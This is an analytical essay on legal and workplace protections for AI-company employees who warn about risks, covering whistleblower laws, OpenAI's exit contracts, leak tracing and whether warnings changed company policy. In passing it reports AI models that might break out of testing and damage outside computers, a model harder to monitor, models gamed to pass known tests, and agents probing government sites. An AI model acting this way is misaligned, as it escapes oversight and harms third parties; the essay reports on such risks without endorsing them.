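Suppose an engineer on a safety team reasonably believes that a model under test could break out and damage other companies' computers. The engineer estimates the damage at $40 million and knows of no law that the company has broken. The table shows what would happen if the employer punished the engineer for telling each of four people. Each row assumes that the law applies where the engineer works.

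| Law | A manager | A regulator | An outside safety group | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Unprotected without a suspected violation | Unprotected without a suspected violation | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| California, SB 53 | Unprotected, because the damage is below the threshold | Unprotected, for the same reason | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| New York, section 740 | Protected if the damage would endanger public health or safety | Protected on the same condition, usually after telling a supervisor | Unprotected | Unprotected |
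| EU Whistleblower Directive | Unprotected without a suspected breach of EU law | Unprotected without a suspected breach | Unprotected | Unprotected without a suspected breach; with one, protected under strict conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill amendment (proposed) | Probably protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably protected on the same condition | Unprotected | Unprotected |

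In New York, whether the law protects an employee who raises a concern depends on whose computers are at risk. A model that could shut down a hospital's systems is plainly a danger to public health, but if it could only damage a software company's servers, the employer would argue that nobody's health or safety was at stake.

The $40 million estimate is well below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. But it is a guess, and the engineer might reasonably think that a model able to break into one company's network could break into a power company's too. An employee who fears the worst and can explain why may therefore have more protection than a colleague who draws a more cautious conclusion from the same results.

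Both Californian rows would change if the company's published framework had promised to isolate such models during testing and nobody had done so. The engineer could then report a violation of SB 53 to a manager or a regulator, whatever the likely damage. An engineer in California would do well to read the framework before writing the report, and to name the promise that the company seems to have broken.

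Bullock and Arnold gave a similar example in 2025, in which tests show that a company's model could carry out devastating cyberattacks, and the company adds weak safeguards and misrepresents the results in public. They thought it highly uncertain whether this was illegal. SB 53 has since made it easier to call the false statements a violation, but only if they concern a catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own framework.

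### Should employees be free to tell a safety group?

Charlie Bullock doubted that the law should protect disclosures to private safety groups. But Nolan reported that Bullock withheld judgment on OpenAI's dismissals because he did not know what information the employees had shared or with whom.

Bullock did not explain his doubt, but his earlier article with Mackenzie Arnold suggests a reason. A government agency can investigate a company, and the law can require the agency to keep secrets. But a private group usually cannot stop a launch, and a company that did not choose the group cannot know how well it protects files. If the law protected disclosure to any organisation that called itself a safety group, an employee could pass on a model's design and call it a warning.

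The case for protection is strongest when official channels have failed. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect disclosures to the press, researchers or the public in any of these situations:

- The employee has already reported the problem and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- The employee reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious.
- The employee reasonably believes that an official report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or concealment.

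Disclosures of classified information would remain unprotected. Gitau and colleagues argue that without such a rule, employees must either stay within channels that may not work or lose all protection by going outside them.

Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing information directly to the public, although such protection has been called unprecedented in the US. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights to save money, and the government later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that whistleblower law could protect his disclosure even though agency regulations had forbidden it. A private company has a stronger claim to secrecy than a government because rivals can profit from its leaked information. The precedent therefore supports protecting some public warnings more than the release of technical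 files.

Neither position fully addresses the case of an engineer who is unsure of the evidence. They may want a specialist to check a result before they accuse anyone, and a government office may not have the right specialist. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This avoids the legal problem, but it won't help if the expert needs to see the log.

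A legislature could allow employees to make confidential disclosures to a short list of approved outsiders. California's SB 813 is a possible starting point. It set up a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If certified evaluators had to protect trade secrets, much of the objection to private groups would disappear. Employees might still distrust an evaluator that depended on AI companies for work.

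Evaluators also need protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an outside testing organisation may discover that an AI company has reported its results selectively. Grassley's bill would probably not cover that researcher, who does not work for the company. Coverage was a similar problem under Sarbanes-Oxley. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries.

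### Why is retaliation hard to prove?

Even when the law covers both the problem and the person it was reported to, the employee still has to show that the report led to the punishment. Employers seldom write that they are firing someone for raising a concern. They cite poor performance, a reorganisation or a broken rule, and the company holds the documents that might show another motive.

SB 53 and Grassley's bill make retaliation easier to prove by dividing the burden of proof. The employee first has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if there were others. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired the employee anyway.

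Suppose a company fires an engineer for copying files to a private laptop, three weeks after the engineer made a protected report to a regulator. The engineer admits the copying but finds an email in which a manager complains about the report. The email could be enough to show that the report was a contributing factor in the firing. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have fired the engineer for the copying alone, such as records of firing other people for the same thing. If it had only warned other employees who copied files, it would probably lose.

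An employee could find it harder to win on the same facts in New York. Section 740 gives the employer a defence if it acted on grounds other than the protected report, and does not require clear and convincing evidence of those grounds. A company with a real but minor complaint about an employee might therefore be more likely to win there, even though New York protects more kinds of warning.

Timing can also help an employee prove retaliation. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation under section 1102.5 if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can try to rebut the presumption. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in federal law. It would help most when an employee can show the timing but has no email revealing the employer's motive. But an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day. The rule could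 also cover too much, since a safety researcher may report possible violations every month as part of the job, and almost any dismissal would then fall within 90 days of a report. Companies could reasonably object that the timing was weak evidence of their motives in such cases.

Winning may not restore what the employee lost, because courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with between 44% and 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded the equity, double back pay for one year would come to between $480,000 and $620,000, roughly the engineer's ordinary pay. The doubling would then only make up for that year's lost equity, and an employee with several years of unvested equity could still lose far more.

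Anonymous reporting can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the company can argue that it could not have punished someone for a report without knowing who made it. Section 1102.5 helps employees whom the company only suspected of reporting, but they still have to prove that it suspected them. An engineer who loses their job after using SB 53's anonymous channel may have to show that the anonymity failed.

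## What keeps employees silent?

Many people who work at AI companies criticise the industry openly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, write in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about slowing the development of the most advanced models. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2024 that safety staff had always been free to voice worries about AI, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. Mowshowitz, who reproduced the post, doubted that confidentiality was the only limit.

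Even if Achiam was right, the rule is hardest on the employees who raise concerns first. An employee can say publicly that AI may be dangerous without revealing secrets, but a failed test or a skipped safeguard is nearly always confidential.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit contract that included a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement agreement, which banned them from criticising the company. The ban lasted for life, and even admitting that it existed would break it, according to a Vox article by Kelsey Piper that Futurism quoted. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

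Employees who leave a company expect to lose their unvested shares, but vested equity is pay for work they have already done. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy clause also prevented former employees who had signed from explaining their silence, so outsiders could easily assume they had no complaints. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, had wondered why so few people spoke up when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. He attributed this mainly to social pressure until he learned about the contracts.

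Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he had 60 days to sign or lose his vested equity. According to AIWI, the equity was worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical and that he would not sign, and the company accepted his decision.

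After Vox revealed the contracts in May, Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published a document from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over its employees' equity. Gizmodo reported that the company's chief strategy officer and its former head of human resources had signed such provisions too, and that some departing employees had only a week to decide.

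Somebody at OpenAI was telling departing staff what they stood to lose, so at least one person there knew about the threat. The chief executive's signature doesn't prove that the chief executive had read every clause.

Within a week of Altman's apology, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo got his equity back, according to Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him without charge. His refusal therefore did not cost him the $2 million, though he could not have known that at the time.

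OpenAI told some former employees that it was releasing them from their agreement not to criticise the company, and told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that he was now free to criticise OpenAI but still barred from saying that he had ever agreed not to. He asked for permission to say so and got it. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, pointed out that her contract could change only in writing signed by both sides, so she was unsure whether an email from OpenAI was enough.

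According to a forum post cited by AIWI, the contracts had bound more than 500 people, of whom only five were publicly confirmed as released. But Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone and that most had not announced it. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them later told her they had been released.

It is harder to say how much silence the contracts caused. Barnes had signed one, and she wrote that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She had sold her equity the year before, and it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. In her experience, three other things did more to discourage criticism: confidentiality agreements, the informal power of AI companies, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She is only one person, but many employees probably first saw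 the threat to their equity when they were leaving, so it cannot explain much of the silence among people who still worked there.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began the releases, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to TIME. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

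1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with money a person has already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
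4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers added that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

Six signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI and might have had something specific to say about it. Those four had not left, so an exit contract could hardly have been what worried them. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing he wanted to warn about.

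OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and civil society, but did not commit to the four principles. Google declined to comment.

### What has changed in the contracts?

OpenAI also dropped a less well-known clause that affected current staff more directly. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote that under the contracts employees signed on joining, they could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause". Breaching confidentiality counted as cause. A researcher who told a journalist about a dangerous test could therefore have lost years of earnings as well as a job.

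OpenAI still had influence over what the equity was worth to the people who held it. The company was privately held, so employees could usually sell only in sales that it arranged. CNBC reported in 2024 that in at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. OpenAI said afterwards that everyone got the same offers at the same price and that it did not expect to change this. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not promised to keep it that way.

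Other companies had used similar agreements on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Meta, by contrast, has enforced its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams.

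None of these changes protects unvested equity. An employer can still end someone's vesting by dismissing them, as OpenAI did with Leopold Aschenbrenner. Employees are also still bound by confidentiality agreements. The law overrides these for some reports to the authorities, but many AI concerns fall outside those exceptions.

### Searching for the source of a leak

OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leak to the press. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. It finds the files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this to The Information, which relied on one person familiar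 with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught any leakers this way.

A search like this reveals little if 2,000 people can open the document, but it nearly identifies the source if only four can. An employee who is among the first to notice a risk, when their information matters most, is likely to be in the smaller group and so gets the least protection from anonymity.

The search for the source of a leak can also point to the wrong person. Suppose an engineer warns a manager about a fault, and a colleague who hears of the warning tells a reporter. The engineer's messages contain all the published details, so the engineer is the obvious suspect. A cautious employee might conclude it is safer never to put a concern in writing, even inside the company.

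Korbak and two colleagues, all dismissed by OpenAI, felt they had to deny being behind an article in The Information about whether the company's Astra model was harder to monitor. They had worked on monitoring and said the article had damaged that work. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for dismissing them.

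Access records can also mislead in other ways. Wang says that her inbox and an executive's appeared as one, that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes. If so, a log would correctly record that she opened the message, but not why.

AIWI thinks the ChatGPT tool was built to deter disclosures. It may well have that effect, since employees who think it works will be careful even if it doesn't. But OpenAI would have reason to look for whoever stole a model design even if it welcomed every safety concern, so the tool is poor evidence of hostility to whistleblowers. A better test would be whether the company searches as hard for executives who give reporters favorable information about a product launch.

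### Keeping a seat at the table

Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for its 2024 report to the US State Department. In an interview for *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), the company's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many of those who shared worries in private expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Harris did not say how many of the experts worked at AI companies, and "many" is his own summary.

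The fear is reasonable, because an engineer who resigns over a moderate fault will not be there to object to a serious one next year. But the same argument will apply next year, when another important decision is coming. People who reason this way can put off speaking up for their whole careers unless they decide beforehand what would be serious enough to make them do it.

A critic can also lose influence without being fired. Barnes listed several things an AI company can do to a critic, such as showing less interest in joint research, applying its confidentiality rules more strictly, or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. Pressure on colleagues is especially effective against people who would risk their own careers but not a friend's, and it would be very hard to prove in court.

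Loyalty to the company's mission can keep people quiet too. Someone who thinks their employer is the most careful AI developer may worry that a scandal would mainly help a less careful rival. But loyalty can also lead people to speak up. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives", and used it to argue for more openness. Loyal employees may be more willing than others to complain to an executive, but less willing to go to a newspaper.

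Outsiders can't easily tell how loyal employees are from what they sign. Aschenbrenner said there was pressure to sign the November 2023 letter against OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz argued that if employees signed to protect themselves, nobody can know how many meant it.

### Doubt, visas and wasted effort

An employee who worries about a model often has to argue against a clean test result. Gladstone warned that safety evaluations can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot confirm that a model has none, and that developers can train a model to pass tests they know in advance. An engineer who accepts this may still hesitate to tell a room of specialists that a model is dangerous just after it has passed its tests. The Gladstone interviews do not show how often such doubt stops people from speaking up. Silence caused by self-doubt is hard to study because people who decide they were probably wrong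 may forget they had a concern.

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their job, so they have more to lose in any dispute with their employer. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Kokotajlo also had 60 days to decide about his equity, so a colleague on a visa could have faced both deadlines at once.

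Employees may also stay quiet because they expect nothing to change. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree with his warning in 2023, but little happened. Such agreement can be more discouraging than a refusal, because an employee can appeal a refusal to the board but has nothing to appeal if the chief executive agrees.

A broken promise may discourage a whole team from raising concerns. OpenAI publicly promised its superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power and used the promise to recruit researchers. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did not keep it. Employees who saw the company break a public commitment would have little reason to expect it to act on concerns raised in private.

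### What have researchers found by asking?

Two interview studies from 2023 provide some evidence, though they predate today's models and most of today's safety teams. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to show results where managers relied on numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed. As a result, those who raised ethical problems took a considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

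A concern can be lost in a reorganisation even if nobody suppresses it. If an engineer spends six months persuading a manager that a test is inadequate and the manager then moves to another team, the engineer has to start again with someone who may know nothing about the problem.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, most of them outside the frontier AI companies. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist. Personal insecurity and company incentives limited what people felt able to do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve the problem. The engineers Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed for a separate study also lacked authority, so training engineers to recognise ethical issues will probably achieve little by itself.

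The most relevant survey is AIWI's, which is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI had published no results by June 2026. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company assesses concerns and which channels they know about. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

Protecting respondents' anonymity makes it hard to check who they are. AIWI plans to recruit through verified routes, ask small questions that only insiders could answer, and look for contradictory responses. It also promises to collect no metadata, but describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. It may be using the word in two senses, but a nervous employee could notice the discrepancy and leave the survey. Those who finish it are likely to trust AIWI already, and may have more complaints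 than their colleagues.

Three in ten employees do not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour, according to a widely reported survey by Writer, which sells AI software. The research firm Workplace Intelligence carried out the survey with Writer between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, according to the firm's *Case Study*. HRreview called the sample British, but Fortune (2026) reported that it covered the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe.

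Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 non-technical employees who used AI at work. It therefore provides no evidence about engineers who build models, but it is better evidence about people who only use AI tools, such as loan officers.

The gap between employees and executives is also smaller than it looks. In the survey, 90% of executives thought staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI, and as many as 70% of employees may have felt safe raising them. An executive could be right about most of the staff and still overlook a large minority who are afraid to speak up.

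Other survey answers suggest why employees who use AI might keep quiet. Sixty per cent of executives planned to lay off people who could not or would not adopt it, so an employee who reports a harmful error may fear seeming unwilling to use it. HRreview also reported that 16% of employees used AI systems their employer had banned. An employee who reports dangerous output from one of those systems has to admit using it.

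### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets, and some of the best concern safety. A document that explains why a safeguard fails also shows how to defeat it. Fortune (2024) reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from it. Gladstone wrote that many technical staff at AI companies privately thought their employers could not stop a skilled attacker from stealing their models. An employee who shares that worry should want fewer copies of sensitive files in circulation. In his own memo, Aschenbrenner urged OpenAI to guard its secrets better.

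Trade secrets matter for safety as well as profit. If a careful company discovers a way to train much more capable models, a leak could give the method to a developer that does little testing. That would speed up the race between developers, even if the employee who leaked the method hoped to slow it.

Secrecy also lets colleagues be frank. Achiam warned the signers of the 2024 letter that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if those staff reserved the right to "scuttle your launch" or criticise it afterwards. Engineers might stop writing down their doubts if any message could appear in a newspaper. The next person with a concern would then find fewer records to support it, and investigators would have less to examine after an accident.

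A company also can't assume that every employee who goes public will have good judgement. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the most mistaken of them may decide for everyone. If 1,000 employees each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous file must be published, the chance that at least one will publish it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Large groups can produce too many leaks for much the same reason that they can produce too few volunteers, which is that nobody coordinates who acts.

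Outside scrutiny also depends on companies' trust. Barnes said she probably took her agreement with OpenAI seriously because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. If evaluators and former employees published whatever worried them, companies would share less with them.

### How far does that case reach?

These arguments support keeping technical secrets, but not a lifelong ban on criticism. A former employee who uses only public facts to say that a company neglects safety gives nothing to a hacker or a rival. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements but kept confidentiality, which suggests that it did not need to ban criticism to protect its secrets.

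The letter's signers wanted people to avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and to use an internal process first if an adequate one existed. Achiam overstated the letter's fourth principle when he thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they liked. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed, argued that the principle was meant to make companies create an adequate internal process. Without some consequence for failing to create one, a company could put it off indefinitely.

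Even so, the fourth principle leaves an employee to decide whether a process was adequate and whether it failed. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought this one went too far. He doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate, and preferred a regulator who could receive secrets in confidence. That would address much of the security objection if the regulator had the staff to understand the material and could keep it safe.

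Hilton's reply was about accountability. An AI company's safety commitments are often voluntary, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether it keeps them. If the company gives a team too little time to finish its tests, the team's members may be the only ones who know. A strict rule of silence would make the company's public promises almost worthless, because it could break them without anyone outside finding out.

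Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's claim about meetings. She said colleagues often invited her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they did not want to release something with a serious flaw and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that teams can welcome an objector, at least one with her standing. But she was describing objections raised internally, so her experience does not show that colleagues would be as welcoming to someone who might make the discussions public.

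How severely a company punishes leaks is also a separate question from whether it needs secrecy. Mowshowitz distinguished between firing someone who leaks, taking their equity and suing them for damages. A company might reasonably stop trusting and fire an employee who has revealed its secrets. It is much harder to see why it should also take money the person earned before the leak, unless it wants to frighten other employees.

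Clearer rules would help both employees and companies. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company could list what staff may share with an approved evaluator, what needs permission and who must answer a request within two days. Employees would then have far less to fear if they followed the list, and a much weaker defence if they ignored it.

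## Do early warnings change what companies do?

Employees who expect to be ignored have little reason to risk their jobs, so it matters whether warnings work. A warning might lead a company to fix a product or a test, or to rewrite one of its rules. It might also prompt a law or an official inquiry, or encourage colleagues to speak up. Any of these changes could have happened without the warning, because the people who made them were often responding to other pressures too.

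### Four changes that followed a warning

Microsoft's image generator is probably the best example of a company changing a product after an employee's warning. Shane Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission on 6 March 2024, and within days CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked several phrases that had produced disturbing pictures. Customers had complained about similar pictures for months, so Jones and the publicity around his letter probably made the fix happen sooner. The fix was narrow, and other ordinary requests still produced violent images.

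The evidence is better in the case of OpenAI's exit contracts. OpenAI had bound departing staff to silence for years, and it began releasing them within days of Vox's report. Nothing else seems likely to have ended the practice that month. Weeks earlier, the company had accepted Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign without changing anything for other people, so his refusal alone was not enough.

The leak of Meta's rules for its chatbots is the strongest example of a disclosure leading to an official inquiry, because officials could hardly have investigated the rules without knowing about them. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the US Senate opened an investigation after journalists published the rules.

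Claims about new laws are weaker. AIWI credits Frances Haugen's testimony with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. But the European Commission had proposed the EU law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of the UK law in May 2021, months before Haugen identified herself. She may still have made both laws stricter. AIWI also writes in one passage that Kokotajlo's case "influenced" California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill, but in another that the direct link is unknown.

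Kokotajlo probably did more to help his colleagues speak. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, less than two weeks after the company began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Some might have signed anyway, but before the releases a former employee who criticised OpenAI risked losing a lot of money.

### Did all six named cases change a company?

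AIWI states that "some form of company-level change" followed in all six cases it names. The table lists the most plausible change in each case alongside other possible causes. AIWI names no change inside Facebook in its announcement, so the table's entry for Haugen is a decision the company made two weeks after *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing her documents.

| Employee | Change at the company | What else could explain it |
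|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism by former staff | Little, apart from Vox's reporting |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft updated some safety features | Complaints from customers and press coverage |
| Jack Poulson | Google dropped its censored search engine | An earlier leak and a letter from about 1,400 colleagues |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook paused work on an Instagram for children | State attorneys general had asked it to drop the product months before |
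| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla recalled two million vehicles | US regulators had opened the investigation in August 2021, long before the press published his files |
| Timnit Gebru | Google reorganised its work on responsible AI | The public row over her departure |

The statement is true but not very informative, because large companies revise products and reorganise departments all the time, and some change would eventually follow almost any complaint. The disclosure looks like the main cause of change only in Kokotajlo's case and perhaps Jones's. In the other cases it was one of several pressures.

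Companies that responded to a warning did not always fix the problem the employee had reported. OpenAI did, and so did Google when it abandoned the search engine. But Google's new management structure for ethics researchers did not address Gebru's warning about the dangers of large language models, and the company went on to build much larger ones. Because AIWI selected the cases, they would be weak evidence of how often warnings succeed even if every company had fixed the problem.

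### Warnings that worked in private

Companies rarely announce that an employee was right, so it is hard to find cases where an internal warning worked. One of the few public cases concerned political spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had donated $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on US elections). Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports, citing one employee, that staff raised concerns with OpenAI's global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed the team's chief, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's connection to the fund.

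On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. According to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article based on internal Slack messages, the company's chief strategy officer had shown staff a preview of the post. The timing suggests that the pressure worked. One of the fund's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", but OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the group, so it is less clear what the staff won.

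Staff at AI companies have unusual power to win such arguments because they are hard to replace. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argued that losing staff could be fatal for an AI company, and that technical employees can influence what it builds and how it tests a model. But the article also says that an employee probably couldn't stop a release alone, because executives control the budgets. Since the article was published in early 2025, OpenAI has said that it has built an "automated research intern". Researchers will have less leverage if AI systems can do more of their work.

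A dispute about political donations is also easier to win than one about a dangerous model. Everyone at the meeting could understand the problem, many employees shared the complaint, and OpenAI could respond by publishing a post. An engineer who wants a launch delayed is asking for something much more expensive, often based on evidence that only a few colleagues can judge.

### Did staff cause OpenAI's training pause?

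In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause of the kind many worried employees had wanted. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff ran smaller experiments and looked for more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

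The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the Hugging Face hack and early evidence about Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It also said rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. It did not mention a warning from staff.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. It based this on several days of internal tests and on "expert assessments", but did not identify the experts.

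The pauses also began before the Astra finding. OpenAI wrote that it had stopped some research immediately after the hack, wherever models could run code or use tools with internet access. By 30 July Altman had said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's existing rules made some slowdown in work on Astra likely even if no one had raised an alarm. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the group that oversees the framework, so the rule did not guarantee a pause.

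Employees must have contributed to OpenAI's slowdown, since somebody ran the tests and read the results. Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development was caused*, which summarises a *TIME* interview, reports that Altman attributed the slowdown to research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. But reporting such findings is part of a researcher's job, and nobody has shown that any researcher had to push the company into the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers, but he heads another company and does not work at OpenAI.

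We can't tell from OpenAI's announcements whether an employee's warning led to the pause, because a company has little reason to credit employees who told it to stop. Internal messages from July might show that an employee did. On the public evidence, an accident and a set of test results explain the pause better than an employee's early warning does.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Two employees had reportedly told executives about this weakness months before the hack, but the company fixed it only after the hack, when the extra computing power was easier to justify. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the runs it covers. OpenAI paused training again in September,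 also after an incident, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

### From Project Maven to Pacing the Frontier

Google employees showed in 2018 that a large group could change a company's plans. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

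Google probably would not have given up the contract that summer without the protest. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. The staff changed what Google did for several years, but they did not stop the work they objected to.

Open criticism at AI companies grew from individuals to the 13 signers of the 2024 letter, and then to more than 1,000 people. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on a new statement from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The statement later reached 1,171 signers.

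*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the document asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the most advanced work.

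The signers asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Headlines such as ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) left out this distinction. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

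John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Many researchers may have held this view already, but a public list of signatories lets each of them see that others share it. In a threshold model, that could lead people to sign who were waiting for others to do so.

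The companies' leaders had little to fear from the petition. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By mid-August all the frontier companies had adopted the mild word "pacing", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Neither company stopped developing new models.

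New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argued in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that signing commits a company to little if it resists binding rules elsewhere. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat several states' proposals for mandatory outside audits.

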